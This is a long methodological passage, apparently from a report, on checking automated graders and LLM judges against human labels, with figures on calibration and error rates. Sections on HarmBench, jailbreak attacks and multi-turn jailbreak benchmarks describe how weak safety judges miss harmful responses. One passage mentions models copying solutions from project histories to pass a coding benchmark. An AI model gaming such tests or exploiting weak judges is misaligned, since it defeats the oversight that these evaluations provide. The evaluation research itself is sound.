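*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority label of three people on 596 responses from HarmBench. This benchmark tests whether models comply with harmful requests. One grader was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the task, and the other three were small open-weight LLM judges. Gao calls sensitivity "recall". The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

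| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share it would report as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Human reviewers labelled about 45% of the responses harmful, but an evaluator could report anything from 3% to 53%, depending on the automated grader. A grader with high precision can still greatly underestimate the share. Qwen2.5-3B was right about nearly nine in ten of the responses it flagged, but it missed 94% of the harmful ones.

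The comparison shows that the company can't infer one error rate from another, or assume that two graders with the same instructions will produce similar scores. It doesn't show that trained classifiers are generally better than LLM judges, because the responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier, and Gao did not tune the judges' prompts or test any large commercial model.

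### Test programs

Test programs need the same validation. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, grades each solution by running tests on it. OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description, according to the blog Useful Machines, and some tests rejected working solutions.

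That percentage doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16% (82 of 500), so that is the minimum. Examining only failures can also miss errors, as reviewing only flagged outputs can. It finds tests that reject good code, but tests that accept bad code are more likely to be among the problems that models pass.

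OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The public set has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so roughly 220 would be affected. Some tasks were too strict, and others were too vague or misleading. Passes could also be misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

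For the company's coding answers, reviewers should therefore read samples of both the solutions that passed the tests and those that failed. They should judge each solution against the task's requirements, because relying on the tests alone would repeat any mistakes in the tests.

### When the human reference is unreliable

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when the reviewers are often wrong. Their errors can make a perfect grader look poor, as an earlier example showed, and can rank a worse grader above it. If a reviewer labels 80% of outputs correctly, a perfect grader will agree with that reviewer on only 80% of them. A grader that agrees on 85% must be repeating some of the reviewer's mistakes, yet it would rank higher.

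In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching from human experts, GPT models and encoders, which are language models often trained as classifiers. The experts' reliability was very low. On standard measures, the encoders achieved what looked like superhuman results on every rating task. But using methods that allowed for errors in the human labels, Hardy found that models were relying on spurious correlations and that both models and people showed racial biases. Hardy also estimated that adding GPT labels to human ratings would make the ratings worse. Still, on certain tasks the encoders could cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias.

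Training reviewers may not be enough to solve the problem. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites a study of 1,324 school evaluators at the end of their training. The evaluators were accurate overall, but individual accuracy varied considerably. Each rated only four videos, so chance probably explains part of that variation.

More agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove that their labels are correct, since they can agree on a mistake. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that projects in education rely too heavily on agreement to decide whether labels are good. They recommend additional evidence, such as expert review and checks on whether using the labels improves students' learning. The company could compare some of its reference labels with software documentation, refund records and clinical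 guidelines. If the reviewers are often wrong, it should correct the reference labels before it changes the grader to match them.

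## Measuring reliability separately for each category of task

An error rate that pools every kind of output is an average, and it may describe none of the categories behind it. In the running example, the grader's sensitivity over the whole calibration set is 0.72 and its specificity is 0.89. Splitting the same 300 outputs by category gives quite different figures:

| | Coding | Support | Medical advice |
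|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (18 of 20) | 0.70 (14 of 20) | 0.60 (15 of 25) |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 0.70–0.97 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.41–0.77 |
| Specificity | 0.95 (76 of 80) | 0.90 (72 of 80) | 0.80 (60 of 75) |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The ranges are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of outputs and z = 1.96, the interval is

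(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give a range of 0.77 to 1.03 for coding, which is impossible at the upper end because no grader can catch more than 100% of the false claims.

In the calibration set, reviewers found false claims in 10 of the 70 medical answers that the grader passed (one in seven) and in 2 of the 78 coding answers it passed (one in 39). If the calibration rates hold for all 2,000 outputs and the company sends out every answer that the grader passes, it will send out about 20 coding answers, 36 support replies and 40 medical answers that contain false claims. Medical advice is a fifth of the outputs but accounts for about two fifths of the grader's misses.

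The pooled figure also depends on the mix of tasks. The grader's sensitivity is about 0.77 when each category is weighted by its share of all 2,000 outputs. If medical advice grew from 400 to 1,000 outputs and coding shrank from 1,000 to 400, the figure would fall to 0.68 without any change in the grader.

These samples are small, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The gap in sensitivity between coding and medical advice is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.51. That interval exaggerates the evidence, because this gap was picked as the largest of three. If the grader were equally sensitive in all three categories, overall differences this large would still appear about 8% of the time. The figure for specificity is about 1%. The evidence that the grader raises more false alarms on medical advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it misses more there.

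Kappa falls here as the error rates rise, and it can be compared fairly across the three categories because false claims are about equally common in each. When false claims are more common in some categories than in others, comparing kappa can mislead, as an earlier section showed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases in which judges' labels mostly matched but their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative, because nearly every label was "safe".

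### Choosing the categories

The company should choose its categories before anyone looks at the errors, because chance alone will make some categories look bad. Suppose a grader's true sensitivity is 0.72 in every category, and the company splits its outputs into ten categories with 20 false claims in each. The grader's measured sensitivity will typically be about 0.87 in the best category and about 0.57 in the worst. If reviewers notice an unexpected pattern in the errors, the company should test it on new outputs.

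The company must also be able to assign an output to a category without knowing its true label. Otherwise it can't apply that category's error rates to the 1,700 outputs that have no reference label.

A grader's reliability can vary widely by subject. Tiwari found that scores from LLaMA-3-8B correlated with human scores at 0.592 on factual knowledge but only 0.026 on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.506 on mathematics but only 0.154 on instruction following, compared with 0.462 for LLaMA-3-8B. One judge's weak subjects therefore don't predict another's, so the company needs new figures for each grader it considers.

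A subject can also be too broad to be a single category. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement between judges and medical experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. Some of that range came from differences in the judges and methods used, but agreement also varied for GPT-4o alone, which reached 0.88 on the quality of medical images and did less well on mental and behavioural health. For example, "medical advice" may need to be divided into dosage questions and general reassurance.

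Reliability can vary with the format of the output, even within a subject. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three LLM judges scored factual correctness with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries. These figures measure the judges' agreement with each other, not with people, and some of the gap may be due to chance, since there were 200 samples per metric.

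Difficulty is harder to define in advance. One option is to group outputs by the grader's confidence, which is available for every output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* divides outputs into equal-sized confidence bands and estimates sensitivity and specificity separately in each, because a single pair of rates mixes easy and hard cases. In its simulations, separate estimates helped most when the judge's error rates differed between the groups.

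Another option is to classify the prompts. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, words its requests in five ways. Three people labelled 200 responses to each kind of request. The judges agreed least with the human majority on covert requests, but the three people also agreed least with each other on those requests. An evaluator who looked only at the judges' figures might have blamed the judges for low agreement in a category that people also find hard. The company should therefore measure agreement between reviewers in each category too.

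A fourth way to divide outputs is by the model that wrote them, and the last part of this section shows how large the differences between models can be. Using every division at once would leave too little data in each group. Three subjects, two formats and four models make 24 combinations, so 300 labels would provide about 12 outputs for each, including two or three false claims.

Yagubyan shows how little can be learned from such small groups. On coding questions, an average of 39% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts went against its own majority, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o-mini was the more consistent judge, with 11% compared with 32%. The differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. The published test results imply ten categories, or about three questions in each. Yagubyan also reports that category explains about 31%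 of the variation between questions. But sorting 29 questions into ten groups at random would explain about 32% on average, or 16% if the calculation counted the two judges separately.

### How many labels each category needs

The number of truly bad outputs needed to measure sensitivity to within a margin d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity. For a sensitivity near 0.8 and a margin of 0.10, that is about 61 bad outputs. If 10% of outputs are bad, reviewers would have to label about 610 random outputs to find them.

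False claims are more common in the running example, which reduces the number of labels needed, but its sensitivities are closer to 0.5, which increases it. Measuring each category's sensitivity to within 0.10 would take about 170 coding answers, 400 support replies and 370 medical answers, or about 950 labels instead of 300. If the company only wanted the error rate on its present 400 medical answers, it would need about half as many medical labels, because it would only have to estimate the errors in the unlabelled half. Specificity needs far fewer labels because most outputs are good.

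Showing that two categories differ takes more data than measuring either one. If the true sensitivities were 0.85 and 0.75, the company would need about 250 bad outputs in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing a larger share of flagged outputs and reweighting, as described in the previous section, can reduce the number of outputs that need review.

Published audits often use a fixed number of responses per category. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping by language models, two authors labelled 50 responses for each of three tasks that an LLM judge graded. With 50 responses, an agreement rate of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. With the 200 per category used in *SciIntBench*, the margin is about four points.

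The stereotyping study also checked a text-matching program on four other tasks, again with 50 responses each. The program was right on 98.5% of the 200 responses. All three errors were in the task that asked a model to continue a passage, so its accuracy was 94% there and 100% on the other three tasks. Three random errors would all fall in the same task about 6% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the program is less reliable on that task. But the researchers also read the three errors and found that matching by overlapping text had selected the wrong option.

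### Partial pooling

The company may not be able to afford 950 labels. It could use the pooled sensitivity for every category, which ignores real differences, or each category's own figure, which may be badly off by chance. Partial pooling is a compromise in which small categories borrow information from the whole. A simple version is

estimate = (caught + m × pooled rate) / (n + m),

where n is the number of truly bad outputs in the category and "caught" is how many of them the grader flagged. The calculation treats the pooled rate as if it were m extra observations, which statisticians call a prior. With a pooled rate of 0.72 and m = 20, the estimates are:

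| Category | Own rate | Partially pooled | Partially pooled with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Support | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Medical advice | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Very high and very low results in small samples tend to be partly luck, so moving them toward the average usually brings them closer to the truth. The adjustment shrinks as the amount of data grows, as the last column shows. It also narrows the interval for medical advice from 0.41–0.77 to about 0.51–0.78.

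The choice of m matters because it reflects how similar the categories are likely to be. A full statistical model estimates m from the data. A rough calculation from the three sensitivities here gives about 13, but three categories are too few to estimate m precisely, so the company should report the result for several values of m.

The main risk is that partial pooling makes an unusually bad category look better. If the grader lacks the knowledge to check dosages, its success on coding answers is no reason to raise its estimated sensitivity on medical answers from 0.60 to 0.65. Partial pooling is reasonable when the company has no reason to expect one category to be worse than the others. It has such a reason for medical advice, so it should also publish the unpooled rate and base safety decisions on the cautious end of the range.

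*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. Each rubric has its own intercept, noise level, and slope linking the judge's scores to human scores. Five human-scored examples barely constrain a rubric's slope, so the model assumes that all the slopes come from one common distribution. The paper recommends investigating the judge's prompt if a rubric's slope is probably below about 0.3, because the judge's scores then carry too little information for any correction to help.

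That warning is least dependable for the rubrics with the fewest examples, and only more human scores can fix this. Partial pooling moves their slopes toward the average, so a judge that fails on a rubric with five examples could still appear acceptable.

### A regression with grader, model and item effects

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds these comparisons into a single regression. The regression estimates both how well a model performs and how its graders behave.

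For scores from 1 to 10, the regression assumes that each response has a position φ on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divide the scale into the ten scores, so a position between c₃ and c₄ most likely produces a score of 4. The gaps between cutpoints can differ, which allows for graders who find it harder to move from 5 to 6 than from 9 to 10. One version of the model is

φ = β₀ + β₁[grader] + β₂[model] + β₃[item] + β₄[grader, item],

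log-odds of a score of j or lower = c_j − φ.

- β₁ is how generous each grader is.
- β₂ is how well each evaluated model does.
- β₃ is how high each item (here, a question put to the models) tends to score.
- β₄ is an interaction. It measures whether a particular grader is unusually generous or strict on a particular item.

An interaction between grader and model can similarly test whether a judge prefers output from its own model family. The researchers also use partial pooling. They treat each human's generosity as a draw from one distribution and each automated grader's as a draw from another, so the estimate for a grader with few scores relies partly on the scores of other graders of the same kind.

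The method is Bayesian, so it starts with prior assumptions about the size of each effect, updates them with the data, and produces a range of plausible values for each effect. The researchers recommend checking whether each added term improves predictions for data not used to fit the model. In their example with groups of graders, the grouped model predicted about as well as the simpler one. In such cases, the researchers advise choosing the simpler model unless there is a theoretical reason to prefer the grouped one.

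The regression can also explain why agreement is low. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between graders was below zero. The fitted model showed that people consistently gave higher scores than the automated graders, while the interactions between grader and item were close to zero. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average tendency to score high or low from the simulated scores. A constant difference like this is easy to subtract, whereas random disagreement would have called for more labels or a better rubric.

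All the examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher who grades answers from language models. They show how to fit and interpret the regression, but not how large these effects are in real graders. Real scores may also violate the model's assumptions, for instance if a grader avoids the ends of the scale.

The company would need to adapt the regression, because it measures how generous a grader is, not how accurate. The reviewers flagged 25% of the medical answers and the grader flagged 30%, so an interaction between grader and category would be small even though the two often flagged different answers. An interaction between grader and item can't isolate this disagreement either when each grader labels each output only once, because it can't be separated from random error. In the simulated example, both models answered each question 25 times, which avoided this problem.

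One solution is to make the reference label Z a predictor of the grader's label L:

log-odds of L = 1 equals a + b × Z + u[category] + v[category] × Z.

When Z is 1, the right-hand side gives the category's sensitivity, and when Z is 0 it gives the false alarm rate. For medical advice without pooling, a + b + u + v is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. Drawing the u and v values from common distributions partially pools both error rates. The company could then add terms for format or for the model that wrote the output without splitting 300 labels into 24 separate groups.

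### Accuracy by attack, model and subject

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well four judges recognise harmful responses when someone is trying to break a model's safeguards. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models using five attack methods. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling service to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 human labels. They checked 90 of the service's labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

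The comparison of attacks and models used 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and model and random guessing would score 50%. On direct requests with no special wording, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.

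Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have solved the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, one judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one with a probability of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Random scores would give 0.5.

Accuracy also varied across subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. This evidence is weaker because the 100 requests covered at least six subjects and accuracy differed considerably between requests, so a few difficult requests could account for a subject's low score.

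The researchers recommend a subset of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. They report the overall average as 57% in one place and 53% in another. They chose the subset based on the judges' accuracy on the same data, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

The type of attack matters partly because some attacks make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The best-of-N attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. It appeared to be the most successful attack against the smallest model, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

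The study's main limit is that people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the number of harmful responses it missed is unknown. The researchers chose this because most attempts fail and labelling thousands of refusals would waste money. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful. The text gives 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but these percentages are swapped, since it also describes the number of responses as falling from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end.

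This selection can make the other judges look far worse than they would in ordinary use. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful responses and correctly pass 90% of harmless ones. They usually make the same false alarms, so the second judge also flags 80% of the harmless responses that the first wrongly flagged. If people label only what the first judge flagged, the second judge will pass 20% of the harmless responses in the sample. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, its accuracy will be about 55%, compared with 90% on all responses.

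Gao's results, described earlier, imply a balanced accuracy of about 91% for a HarmBench classifier on responses that had not been filtered this way. The difference from 45–58% is probably due to both the harder attacks and the selection, but the study can't separate their effects. The study is still useful evidence about attack research, where a single flagged response often counts as a success and how often flags are right matters most.

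### One judge, five graded models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, compared two judges with human labels separately for each of five models. Their benchmark tests whether models give harmful answers over several turns of conversation. They published percent agreement, kappa and the false alarm rate, and for every model these figures match a sample of 149 responses. The numbers of harmful responses and the sensitivities in this table are calculated from them:

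| Graded model | Harmful, according to people | Llama Guard: sensitivity | Llama Guard: false alarm rate | GPT judge: sensitivity | GPT judge: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 134 of 149 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 of 149 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 of 149 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 of 149 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
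| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 of 149 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The GPT judge's pooled sensitivity is 0.43, which is far from its sensitivity on any of the five models. An evaluator who relied on the judge's raw labels would conclude that DeepSeek-7B was the safest of the five, with 3% of its responses harmful compared with 87% of GPT-4.1-mini's. People judged at least 90% of each model's responses to be harmful.

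The false alarm rates are less certain, because three of the models gave only 9 to 15 harmless responses. The GPT judge's results also need confirmation. It flagged 27% of DeepSeek-7B's responses on the full benchmark but 3% in this sample. The paper lists GPT-4o-mini as the judge for the main experiments and GPT-4.1-mini for the human comparison, so the two figures may come from different judges.

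Song and colleagues also compared judges by subject on DeepSeek-7B's responses. Agreement between Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge was 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice and 91% for financial theft and economic crimes. These figures appear to be the share of responses flagged as harmful by one judge that the other also flagged, so they depend on which judge's flags are the starting point. If one judge flags 50 responses and another flags the same 50 plus 100 more, the share is 100% in one direction and 33% in the other. The 22% could therefore mean that one judge is much stricter about legal advice. Deciding which judge is more accurate would require human labels for each subject, but the comparison with human labels is broken down by graded model, not by subject.

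## Using a grader's confidence to decide which labels to trust

An error rate for a group of labels doesn't show which ones are wrong, but a confidence score for each label can help identify them. If most of the grader's mistakes are among its low-confidence labels, the company in the running example can have people check those labels and accept the rest.

### Sources of confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence and sorts them into three families: token probabilities, consistency across repeated answers, and the model's own statement of its confidence. An evaluator with several graders can also use the agreement between them to estimate confidence in a label.

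A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If an LLM judge answers "yes" or "no", the probability of the answer it chose can serve as its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token for "true". The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

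| Source | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Often too high, and some providers don't reveal it |
| Stated percentage | A few words or one short call | Can be as high for wrong labels as for right ones |
| Share of repeated runs that agree | One full call per run | A repeated mistake gets full confidence |
| Agreement between different graders | One call per grader | Graders can share a mistake |

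*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages as sources of confidence, using four open-weight judges and three sets of human preferences. It scored each source by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Token probabilities scored between 0.66 and 0.80. Stated percentages scored between 0.45 and 0.50, so they are useless for choosing which labels to check.

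Newer models' stated confidence seems more informative, at least about their own answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, recent models were generally right more often on multiple-choice questions when they stated higher confidence. But on a benchmark that included images, all eight models were overconfident, with average confidence about 10 to 60 percentage points above their accuracy.

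### How many repeated runs a stable verdict needs

Yagubyan treated the majority of 50 runs as a judge's settled verdict and calculated how often fewer runs would reach the same verdict. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for 90% agreement on average, and 11 were enough for 95%.

Those averages cover questions that needed very different numbers of runs. On the 14 questions where the judges were most consistent, three runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15 questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 runs for high-variance questions without making clear that this is for the 90% level.) The exact counts may not apply to other judges.

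If a grader favours one answer in 80% of runs, the majority of seven runs will match that preference at least 95% of the time. If it favours one answer in only 60% of runs, reaching the same 95% takes about 65 runs. It therefore makes sense to run the grader a few times on every output and add more runs only where the results are divided. If 20 runs are still split almost evenly, a person should look at the output, because further runs would only measure a weak preference more precisely.

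Turning down a judge's randomness setting reduces the variation in its verdicts but does not remove it. When the setting was lowered to zero, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one of Yagubyan's judges and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons ten times each, also at zero. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the comparisons. On the other ten comparisons, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time.

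Agreement between runs measures only test–retest reliability, so a grader that repeats the same mistake every time will still appear fully confident.

### Agreement between graders and the confidence of human reviewers

Different graders often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined confident errors by JEV, a commercial grader that returns a probability for each label but no explanation. Other LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels instead, and agreement among graders can't distinguish the two.

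Human reviewers' confidence should be checked in the same way. The company could ask reviewers to give their confidence in each label as a percentage, show them some outputs again after a few weeks, or compare their labels with those of colleagues. Repeats and second opinions take reviewers' time, and a reviewer can be consistently wrong about a drug, just as a model can.

A reviewer can state a confidence percentage in a few seconds, but the company still has to check it. Suppose a reviewer claims 90% confidence on 50 medical answers and a panel of specialists agrees with 40 of the labels. The reviewer was right 80% of the time, so they were overconfident. This check depends on the panel being more reliable than the reviewer. Reviewers also use the scale differently, so one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%.

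The company should also ask reviewers why their confidence is low. A reviewer who doesn't know the drug should pass the answer to someone who does, but one who thinks the rubric allows both labels has found a problem with the rubric.

### Calibration

A grader is calibrated if its stated chances of being right match how often it is right. Labels with 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. The company can check this by dividing the 300 calibration items into three groups by confidence, counting a label as right when it matches the reference label:

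| Mean confidence | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 180 | 166 | 0.922 | 0.048 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 64 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 25 | 0.625 | 0.025 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each group:

(180/300) × 0.048 + (80/300) × 0.050 + (40/300) × 0.025 ≈ 0.045.

The grader is clearly overconfident in the top group, where its confidence implies about five errors but it made 14. The gap in the bottom group means little, because a share based on 40 labels typically varies by about eight percentage points by chance.

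The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong label with confidence 0.97 has a squared difference of 0.94, compared with 0.36 for a wrong label with confidence 0.60. If each label's confidence equals its group's mean, the grader's Brier score is 0.119.

Expected calibration error can be low even when confidence is useless. A grader that assigned 0.85 to all 300 labels would have an expected calibration error of zero, since it is right 85% of the time, but the company couldn't use that confidence to find the mistakes. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.128. Badshah and colleagues found a real case on one benchmark, where the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest calibration error of the four methods tested (0.059) but an AUROC of 0.485.

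The company could correct its grader's overconfidence by replacing 0.97 with 0.92 and adjusting the other groups in the same way. That would improve the Brier score only from 0.119 to 0.117, because the grader's main weakness is that its confidence separates right labels from wrong ones only moderately well. The AUROC is 0.69, and almost a third of the errors are in the top confidence group.

LLM judges are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports a calibration error of about 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo on one set of human preferences, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities or stated percentages.

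A grader can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one category. Suppose 40 of the 180 top-confidence labels are for medical answers, and these 40 include eight of the 14 errors. The grader would then be right on 80% of these medical labels and 96% of the other top-confidence labels, at the same stated confidence.

### Referring uncertain labels to people

The company can now compare three policies:

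| Policy | Sent to people | Accepted | Errors among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 300 | 45 (15.0%) |
| Refer the lowest group | 40 | 260 | 30 (11.5%) |
| Refer the two lowest groups | 120 | 180 | 14 (7.8%) |

Reviewers would find errors in about one in three labels in the lowest group and one in five in the middle group, compared with about one in seven if they checked labels at random. Checking the lowest group is therefore clearly worthwhile, but checking the middle group would find only slightly more errors than random checking. The company might review middle-group labels on medical advice and accept those on support replies.

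People should still check a random sample of the accepted labels, or the company would never see the grader's most confident mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* applies the weighting described earlier to outputs grouped by confidence level. The method works even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

When outputs are grouped by confidence, the accuracy estimate depends on how human checks are divided between the groups. The researchers simulated 200 human checks of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when each group received the same number of checks, and by 2.5 points when checks were allocated in proportion to group size. Simple random sampling, which ignores confidence, would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only modestly with proportional allocation and made the estimate worse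 with equal allocation.

### Guaranteeing a level of agreement

The company may want to promise that at most 10% of its accepted labels are wrong. The observed 7.8% isn't enough to support that promise, because 180 labels may contain fewer errors than usual by luck. *Trust or Escalate* introduced a method for LLM judges that allows for this:

1. Start with the strictest confidence threshold and count the accepted labels and the errors among them.
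2. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using a method that gives too low a bound at most 10% of the time.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold and repeat.
4. Stop when the bound exceeds the target, and use the last threshold that passed.

With the running example's three groups, the bounds are:

| Accepted labels | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
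| 180 | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| 260 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 300 | 15.0% | 18.0% |

A target of 15% would let the company accept 260 labels, and a target of 12% would let it accept 180. It could not promise 10% with any of these thresholds. Even with no errors, the company would need 22 accepted labels to support a 10% limit and 230 to support a 1% limit.

Jung and colleagues combined this method with a cascade, which tries a cheap judge first, passes low-confidence cases to a stronger one, and gives no verdict if the last judge's confidence is also too low. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 calibration items and a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of items. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the intended 90% of splits. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of items but met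 the target in only 42% of splits.

The paper also proposes a new way to estimate a judge's confidence, called Simulated Annotators. It prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset. But when the examples had random labels, the error still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and a smaller part from imitating real people.

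Because of the extra prompts, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one, it cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4 and covered 60.9% of items, compared with 63.2% with five.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and future items come at random from the same source. The company's calibration set violates this assumption because it over-represents medical advice. To correct for this, the company would have to either set a separate threshold for each category, with only 100 labels in each, or reweight the labels and adjust the bound. It would also need new thresholds after changing the grader version, because the new version may use the confidence scale differently.

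Jung and colleagues tested one departure from the assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. But all the answers came from the same collection of conversations, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would perform if the subject changed, for example from coding to medical advice.

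SCOPE, a successor from 2026, accepts more labels because its guarantee is weaker. It requires that the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted labels, not exceed the target. For the company's top group this is 15/180, or 8.3%, so SCOPE would allow a 10% target, which the earlier method would not. But SCOPE controls the error rate on average over many possible calibration sets, and the company has only one, so its own error rate could be above 10%.

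Badshah and colleagues also reduced position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Coverage varied much more. On MT-Bench, the smallest judge could give a verdict on 25% of comparisons and the largest on 54%. With a 5% target, even the largest judge covered only 7%.

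*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. This gave verdicts on more items than a single mode did, and the observed error rate stayed within the target in every test. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds on recent data and recalibrating when they drift. It leaves open how people should review the items that the judges decline.

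All these methods offer guarantees of agreement with human labels. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that its guarantees do not certify correctness. If the company's reviewers regularly miss one kind of dosage error, a grader that also misses it can satisfy any of these guarantees.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test with current models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence met a threshold fixed in advance, and sent the other comparisons to GPT-6. On 1,610 new comparisons, this combination sent 31% to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, and was 0.9 points more accurate. On two harder sets of tasks, it sent 74% to GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

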